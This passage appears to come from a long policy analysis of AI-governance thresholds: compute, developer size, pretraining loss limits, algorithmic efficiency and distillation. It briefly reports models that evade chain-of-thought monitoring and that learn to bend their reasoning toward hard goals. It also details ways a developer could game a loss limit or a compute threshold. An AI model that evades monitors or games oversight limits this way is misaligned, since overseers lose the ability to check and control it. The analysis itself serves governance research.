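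Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would need a court's approval to block a model. These complaints concern how the government would treat covered developers, not which developers it would cover. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

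Amodei's position has since moved further towards evaluation. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Amodei now wants companies to assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins. As a way to slow development, he prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency over a cap on compute.

### Three companies compared

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of criteria matters. Assume that each model described is the largest its company has trained.

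- A rich developer spends $5 billion a year on AI research and earns $3 billion from AI. Its best model is efficient and took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- A startup spends $300 million a year and earns $20 million. It put most of its money into one model of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- A small firm spends $5 million a year and earns $2 million. It distilled a stronger company's model into one of 10²⁴ FLOP that is nearly as good at cyberattacks.

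| Rule | Rich developer | Startup | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes | No |
| More than $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | No |
| Either of those two | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Basic reports only | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Only if the Commission designates the model |
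| More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a dangerous evaluation result | If a test finds the danger | Yes | If a test finds the danger |

SB 53 does poorly here because the rich developer is efficient enough to fall outside the law completely. Anthropic's framework covers that developer, but it exempts the startup even from the basic reports that California requires. The EU's rules could reach all three companies, though the startup would have systemic-risk duties even if its model was harmless, at least until the Commission accepted its argument against them. The rules cover the small firm only if someone evaluates its model or the Commission singles it out.

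### When a small company has the dangerous model

The main weakness of any test based on developer size is that it can miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model, and changes in how developers train models could make this worse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large pretraining runs limited frontier development to companies that regulators could identify by their chip and energy use. If developers can get similar abilities with less pretraining, more small companies could produce a dangerous model, and regulators would find it harder to identify them.

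Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but they argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced models would keep posing risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had dangerous models, lawmakers could write a second set of company rules for them. They doubt that the number would stay manageable for long, and they admit that they don't have a very good answer for that case. Strict controls on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

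A partial remedy is to put duties on the company whose model the small firm copies. Under Anthropic's framework, large developers would watch for unauthorised distillation and have channels to report it to the government and to each other. This could stop a firm that has to send many thousands of questions to a hosted model, but not one that downloads an open model and distils it on its own computers.

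Lawmakers could also add a capability test that applies to companies of any size. Anthropic says this may make sense as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, and Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider it for models with clearly dangerous abilities. But a small firm would again have a reason not to test its model. Letting the regulator decide whether a model meets the test, as the EU does, removes most of that problem, but the regulator still has to notice the firm and get access to the model.

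The gap would matter more if a federal law exempted small developers and also stopped states from regulating them. Anthropic's June framework opposes overriding state law unless Congress enacts a rigorous federal regime, and even then would limit the override to the functions that Congress takes over. Hashim reports that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI.

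Ball and Ramakrishnan, like Anthropic, also want governments to invest in defences that work no matter who trained the model, such as more secure infrastructure, disease surveillance and medical stockpiles. Anthropic warns that the most important of these take years to build and can't be set up during a crisis.

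## The case for pretraining loss as a shared limit

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any post-training. This measure falls between training compute, which is an input to the model, and capability tests, which measure what the finished model can do. He also wanted companies to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better. A misleading measure would do more damage in such a limit than in most compute thresholds, which only pick out models for closer scrutiny.

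### Calculating the loss

To measure loss, a developer gives the model a text that it did not see in training. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the developer looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, takes its negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

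L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

where T is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones. Suppose the text is a four-token line of code, "return total / count".

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| total | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| / | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| count | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.86 |

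A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Nearly half of this model's loss comes from one token, "total", to which it gave a low probability. If a better model gave that token a probability of 0.4, the loss would drop to 0.69.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.4 equally likely tokens each time. Log-perplexity is therefore another name for the loss. The loss also shows how far the model could compress the text, because a token with probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.69 equals about one bit per token. Pachocki relies heavily on this connection. He thinks of pretraining as training a compressor, and of most other techniques as ways to use the resulting intelligence.

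Better algorithms can lower a model's loss without any increase in training compute. The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 below Gopher's for almost the same compute, because DeepMind divided Chinchilla's compute better between parameters and data. A better architecture or cleaner data would also lower loss. So a company that doubled its efficiency could train a stronger model without exceeding a limit on compute, but a limit on loss would still constrain it. Tenobrus, an employee of the AI evaluation group METR speaking personally, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

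Loss is less useful as a limit before training starts, because a developer can only forecast it at that point. During pretraining, the developer can measure loss repeatedly and stop at an agreed level.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki had already called for shared safety standards in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. He said this was becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining are much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. A lower loss may therefore mean that more of a model's thinking happens where OpenAI's current monitors can't read it, which is a good reason to watch loss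 in particular.

In the November post, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Once a model reached about 0.76, it started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Converted to probabilities as in the worked example, these losses mean that the typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

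Extrapolating from this, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent. He does not know what those capabilities will be and says that companies may not be testing for them today. The earlier record is little help in guessing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range is an informed guess about when to expect surprises. It is some use in deciding when to slow down, but it can't replace a capability threshold tied to a particular danger.

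*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Manheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki wants companies to have shared norms for evaluating models in that window, and for attacking the arguments that those models are safe, by the time they first use them. He also wants "common limits" based on "perplexity and other measurements". Companies would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. More limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

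Suppose companies set the first limit at 0.72. A company whose new model was approaching that loss would stop pretraining it, even if it had chips and data to spare, and resume only after reaching the milestone. Pachocki thinks such a measure would keep working however much of AI development became automated. That seems right for pretraining, because the test doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system designed the training run.

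### How fast the loss is falling

Two days later, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

A limit would apply much sooner at the new rate. Loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in only five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate. That would leave companies very little time to agree on a limit, let alone develop a better way to monitor their models.

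One reason to be careful with the new rate is that the steep line covers less than a year of models. Cotra and colleagues show OpenAI's latest internal model on their graph but leave it out of the fit, and discuss what further data would help interpret the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

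Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then scaled up quickly on chips it already had. gw does not claim this is certain, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is consistent with this explanation, since it describes notably little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow once it has used its backlog of research. Pachocki, however, thinks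 a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

The earlier, flat part of the curve matters at least as much for anyone who wants to use loss as a limit. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The models still improved during that time. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and on that scale OpenAI's best model rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December, when the company released GPT-5.2 Pro. That is about 15 points a year, close to the long-run trend for the best models.

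The opposite mismatch also occurs. In 2026 the loss curve bends sharply, while ECI and another capability index, MCI, stay on trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that this may happen because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so two models with similar pretraining can gain different amounts from being allowed to write at length. METR had reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual research.

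### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Loss falls over time on both companies' curves, but each company measures it on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values.

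Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" and said it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also shared Pachocki's wider aim, which he described as avoiding recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems) without human oversight. He objected to basing a limit on loss.

One objection is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with AECI, Anthropic's own index of capability:

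| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

These are a handful of models that Kaplan chose to make a point, but a broader test points the same way. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a simple formula:

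ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

Models with the same loss improved by 6.9 points a year through everything other than pretraining (the constant c). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, freezing pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

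Ivanov points out that halving the speed might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowdown. He is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially under a limit. The doubt about a limit seems more serious, because his data come from a period when companies could improve pretraining freely. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to move their chips and researchers to post-training.

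Kaplan separately objects that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki had given a reason to think so in September. *An Alien Mind* describes how a model that starts with well-meaning thoughts can, after enough training on very hard goals, learn to bend those thoughts to reach the goal. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore slow overall progress while encouraging the stage of training that Pachocki himself associates with this failure.

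This is the strongest part of Kaplan's reply, and it doesn't contradict much of what Pachocki wrote, since Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" alongside loss. A second limit, on reinforcement learning, would answer the objection, but someone would have to work out what to count.

### Gaming a loss limit

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company can change its loss figure by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently. Under a limit, a company would want its loss to look higher than it was. Heim and Koessler had rated loss as hard to circumvent, but Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the capabilities that matter.

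Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has an infinite loss on any text containing one but could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. A milder version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a developer trains a model to give a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each time the token appears, it adds 20.7 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.2. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then score about 0.90, roughly the same as GPT-4o, and the developer could undo the change in post-training.

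An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would notice such a crude trick. It would be harder to object if a company left some code out of pretraining and trained the model on it later, since there can be ordinary reasons to do that. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test set is easy, but thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives. He may be right, since capability tests have the same weakness.

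Even honest evaluators can get different figures for the same model and text. In Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, GPT-2 has a perplexity of 19.44 when the evaluator cuts the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The model then has almost no earlier text to use at the start of each block. Overlapping the blocks gives each prediction more context and usually lowers the perplexity. A shared limit would have to specify details like this in advance.

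### Tokens and bytes

Loss is an average per token, and companies use different tokenizers to split text into tokens. Manheim raised this problem on the day Pachocki's post appeared. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict on average and the loss per token is lower. Comparing these losses directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

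For example, two models might predict a 3,000-byte test text equally well, with the negative logarithms of the probabilities each model assigns adding up to 600 (in English text or code, a byte is usually one character).

| | Model with tokenizer A | Model with tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 750 | 1,000 |
| Total over the whole text | 600 | 600 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
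| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would allow the first model and forbid the second, even though both predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes removes the difference, because a text has the same number of bytes however a company splits it into tokens.

A similar problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. The company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 3 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, the loss per token would rise by almost 0.03, enough to hide more than a year of progress at the pre-2026 rate. That could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain why the loss began to fall so fast in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

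Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly responded to the tokenizer objection by saying that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, because measuring loss per byte fixes the problem Manheim raised, apart from a small error. That error arises because the same text can often be split into tokens in more than one way, and the usual calculation counts only the probability the model assigns to the split the tokenizer produces.

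But loss per byte doesn't make scores on different texts comparable. A codebase full of repeated, conventional code is easier to predict than one full of unusual algorithms, and OpenAI and Anthropic each test on private code that the other cannot see. They would need a common test set, which could end up in the training data if they published it. This would lower the measured loss and make a model look closer to the limit than it was, so companies would have a reason to keep the test set out of training.

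Ivanov's study shows one way to build a common test. He adjusted the losses so they didn't depend on the tokenizer, and used text dated after the knowledge cutoffs of all 19 models. He tried web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This partly answers another criticism of OpenAI's curve, that losses on code may fall just because newer models train on more code. But Ivanov could download the raw pretrained models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give an outside evaluator access to theirs, or run a common test themselves and let someone check the results.

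### What the companies have yet to settle

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on more than the exchange might suggest. Both have published loss curves that companies normally keep secret, and both want shared measures for pacing development. Both also think that progress should depend on how well people can understand and monitor the models, and neither proposes to rely on loss alone.

Kaplan would track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He promised to share data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic had already published figures of this kind in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer than loss to the dangers that worry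 both companies, but they seem harder to standardise, because two companies could easily disagree about what counts as research done by AI.

Pachocki's proposal does not yet set a level for the first limit. He expects new capabilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, so a cautious limit would presumably be higher, but he does not say by how much. He also does not specify which other measurements would count, or exactly what would qualify as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

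It is also unclear who would check the figures. In September, Pachocki suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI's November essays name no outside verifier. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. Evaluators with that much access could measure the loss of a raw pretrained model themselves.

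Some critics think a loss limit restricts the wrong thing. Stein-Perlman argues that a company held at a fixed loss would keep discovering better algorithms. If a rival stole them, or the company abandoned the limit, capability could jump suddenly. He would rather cap the compute available for AI development or, failing that, delay the use of new models. Manheim would first stop all training until companies had agreed on rules.

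Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause. This is a problem for any limit that depends on a safety milestone, whether the limit uses loss or Kaplan's broader set of measures. Kaplan himself calls the current evidence preliminary and circumstantial, and says a reliable science of alignment does not yet exist.

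## Has training compute tracked capability?

A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is almost always more capable. When the difference is less than tenfold, training compute has become a poor guide to which model is better. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls from year to year, because developers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently.

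### The evidence for a link

The best evidence comes from scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly as compute grows across eight orders of magnitude. Benchmark scores also rise with compute, but along an S-shaped curve that is flat where a test is too hard or too easy for the models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU after 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP of training, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 per cent after about 120 times as much. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, considers compute to have been a reasonable proxy for capability when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining then took 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, and larger runs consistently produced stronger models.

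A single benchmark covers too little of the range to show the long-run relationship. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that gives 50 per cent when C equals D. Fitting all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test. The formula contains nothing about compute or release dates, so the method doesn't build in a relationship with either.

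Six of the resulting scores appear below, beside what Epoch AI has estimated about each model's training compute.

| Model | Capability score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | Undisclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | More than GPT-5 |
| o1 | 2.28 | Probably less than 20 per cent above GPT-4o |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2.51 | About five times GPT-5 |
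| GPT-5 | 2.65 | Less than GPT-4.5 |

The best score available rose by about 0.55 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate closely, even if they are unrelated, so this trend is weaker evidence of a link than it may seem. A fairer test compares models from about the same date that were trained with different amounts of compute.

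Training compute has been a poor guide to capability among recent frontier models. GPT-5 came out a few months after GPT-4.5, used less training compute and scored 0.56 higher, which is about a year's progress at the frontier. A piece listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 also came out only a month after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher with about a fifth of the compute.

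The pace of progress has also diverged from the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers call the decline in the training compute needed for a given capability "algorithmic progress", though better training data may account for much of it. The simplest way to measure it is to choose a level of capability and track how quickly the least training compute used to reach it has fallen. Researchers also estimate it by fitting a statistical model to the compute, capability and release dates of many AI models.

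Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (February 2026), collects the main estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls, including ones by Parker Whitfill and colleagues and by Aaron Scher. Each figure below is the factor by which that compute falls in a year.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
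| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on a 2024 study, estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2 to 6 per year. Dario Amodei's guess for 2025 was about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* weights the trends at different capability levels to get its much higher figure, which would mean that the compute needed halves every two months.

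These estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. Most developers keep their training compute secret, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. Comparing just Grok 4 and GPT-5, for example, implies a fivefold saving in compute in one month, which would be an implausible 5¹² (about 240 million) in a year. Some statistical models also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too fast. Nearly all the estimates provide little information about post-training, because developers publish so little about its compute.

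The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to match an ability that another developer's model already has. Later developers can learn from the first model's outputs and published methods. A regulator who wants to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears needs to know how much compute the first developer requires, and that amount probably falls more slowly.

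Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Ho reports that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to the change of architecture. If this holds for later improvements, a start-up with a small budget benefits less than the headline rates suggest, and a compute threshold goes out of date more slowly. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the results to a run of 10²³ means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

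Ho's tenfold guess, which includes post-training, seems a sensible middle figure, though it may not be accurate to within a factor of three. Even the low estimates imply rapid change for a law that takes years to amend.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two sources of progress in one number:

effective compute = E × C

where C is the actual training compute and E is how many times more efficient the developer's methods are than those of some starting year. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then E = gᵗ after t years. A model with the same ability as one from the starting year has the same effective compute, so

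gᵗ × C(t) = C(0), or C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

If a dangerous ability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP and efficiency triples each year, then three years later the same ability requires 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would be far below California's threshold and also below the EU's. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
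|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 12 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe, since it implies that a run with about 1/700 of GPT-3's training compute could produce the ability. Rates that high may describe a short burst of catching up but can't describe three years of progress in general.

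The formula also shows how much of recent progress came from raw compute. If compute in the largest runs grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew fifteenfold, and raw compute supplied about 60 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew tenfold, the share is about 40 per cent. On either assumption, a tenfold advantage in training compute, which is the gap between the EU's threshold and California's, equals only seven to ten months of progress at the frontier.

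A regulator could in principle set the threshold in effective compute, or lower it each year by formula, but uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves makes this difficult. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 2.5 × 10²⁵ if efficiency doubled each year, and to 4 × 10²², about an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-3, if it rose fiftyfold each year. Both rates are within Ho's 80 per cent range. Effective compute also uses one efficiency figure for the whole industry, although companies differ and some methods work only at large scale.

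### Reinforcement learning

The clearest case of capability rising with little extra training compute is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in 2024. OpenAI probably built it by training GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI thinks that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that the same amount of additional pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

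Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expressed the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a model would have needed to match o1. For GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

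A model pretrained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, plus 10 per cent more for reinforcement learning, would have an official count of 2.2 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of California's threshold. On hard science questions, however, it would perform like a model pretrained in the old way with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

Ninefold is a rough figure, since the same method gave anything from no gain to a hundredfold gain across other benchmarks and models. The estimate also includes the benefit of thinking for longer when answering. Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed roughly half of the gain to the extra training and half to the extra thinking, or about a factor of three each. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and scores barely rose on tests of writing fiction and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

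The largest gains came on tasks like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. Whether an exploit works is also easy to check, so reinforcement learning ought to improve hacking ability quickly. A plan for a biological attack is much harder to check automatically.

Earlier research on fine-tuning had suggested that post-training mattered far less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, because smaller amounts improved a language model's performance by less than about 2 per cent. Its evidence came from models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or do mathematics, before reasoning training became common. Reasoning training gave o1 a 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond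 with a smaller share of compute.

Reinforcement learning won't always use so little compute. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, it would go from a tenth of the total to overtaking pretraining within half a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as developers' budgets. The EU and California both count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, so the growth would begin to show up in their totals. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning would still count the same as a FLOP of pretraining, and nobody has shown that they add the same amount of capability.

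In his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz infers from the flat stretch in OpenAI's pretraining loss that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

### More compute for each answer

A developer or user can also make up for less training by using more compute on each answer, and no current threshold counts that. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000 above the most economical level usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that raising inference compute by a factor of 100,000 to a million reduces it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

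So an ability that would normally require 10²⁶ FLOP of training might be available from a model trained with 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold. If it were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was, such a model would have about 91 billion parameters. It would use about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer with a thousand times the compute would take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly eight minutes on a single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

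Running a smaller model many times instead of training a larger one is inefficient for a company with millions of customers. After around 550 million answers produced this way, the extra inference would have used more compute than training the larger model. An attacker who needs a few hundred good answers would stay far below that number. The people a threshold is meant to guard against can therefore make this substitution with the least compute, provided they can obtain the smaller model and tell which of its many attempts is right.

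That proviso limits the danger, because a novice can't use a program to find out which of many laboratory protocols will work, as they could with software exploits. Pistillo and Villalobos also say that the exchange holds only within limits, and a model that lacks a fact won't acquire it by reasoning for longer, though it may find it through a web search.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for inference when calculating thresholds. It is hard to see how this would work for a model with published weights, since the developer can't know how much compute each user will use. For hosted models, the cloud company can at least see the usage. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but that none is adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself.

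### Distillation

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, a roughly thirtyfold reduction in compute. For language models in general, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a reduction of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. A regulator following their proposal might treat a distilled model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as if it had taken up to 2 × 10²⁵, which would bring it above the EU's threshold. A related technique, in which the developer enlarges a partly trained model and continues training it, cuts training compute by 20 to 76 per cent.

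Distillation is now routine at large companies. Meta trained its small and medium Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger model, Behemoth, and Behemoth's training compute doesn't count towards theirs.

Distillation still requires a teacher, however. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing abilities with less compute but can't take a student beyond what the best teacher can do. A compute threshold could therefore still catch the first model with a dangerous ability and miss later copies that took less compute to train. The threshold works this way only if the regulator knows about the teacher. A company that keeps a very large model for internal use and releases only its students may have no product above the threshold.

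### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's models show several of these effects at once. The Chinese company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and released it in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Reinforcement learning added roughly a fifth to the compute, for a total of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's own reports compare the models with their rivals as follows.

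| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 88.6% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 88.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Undisclosed | 91.8% | 75.7% |
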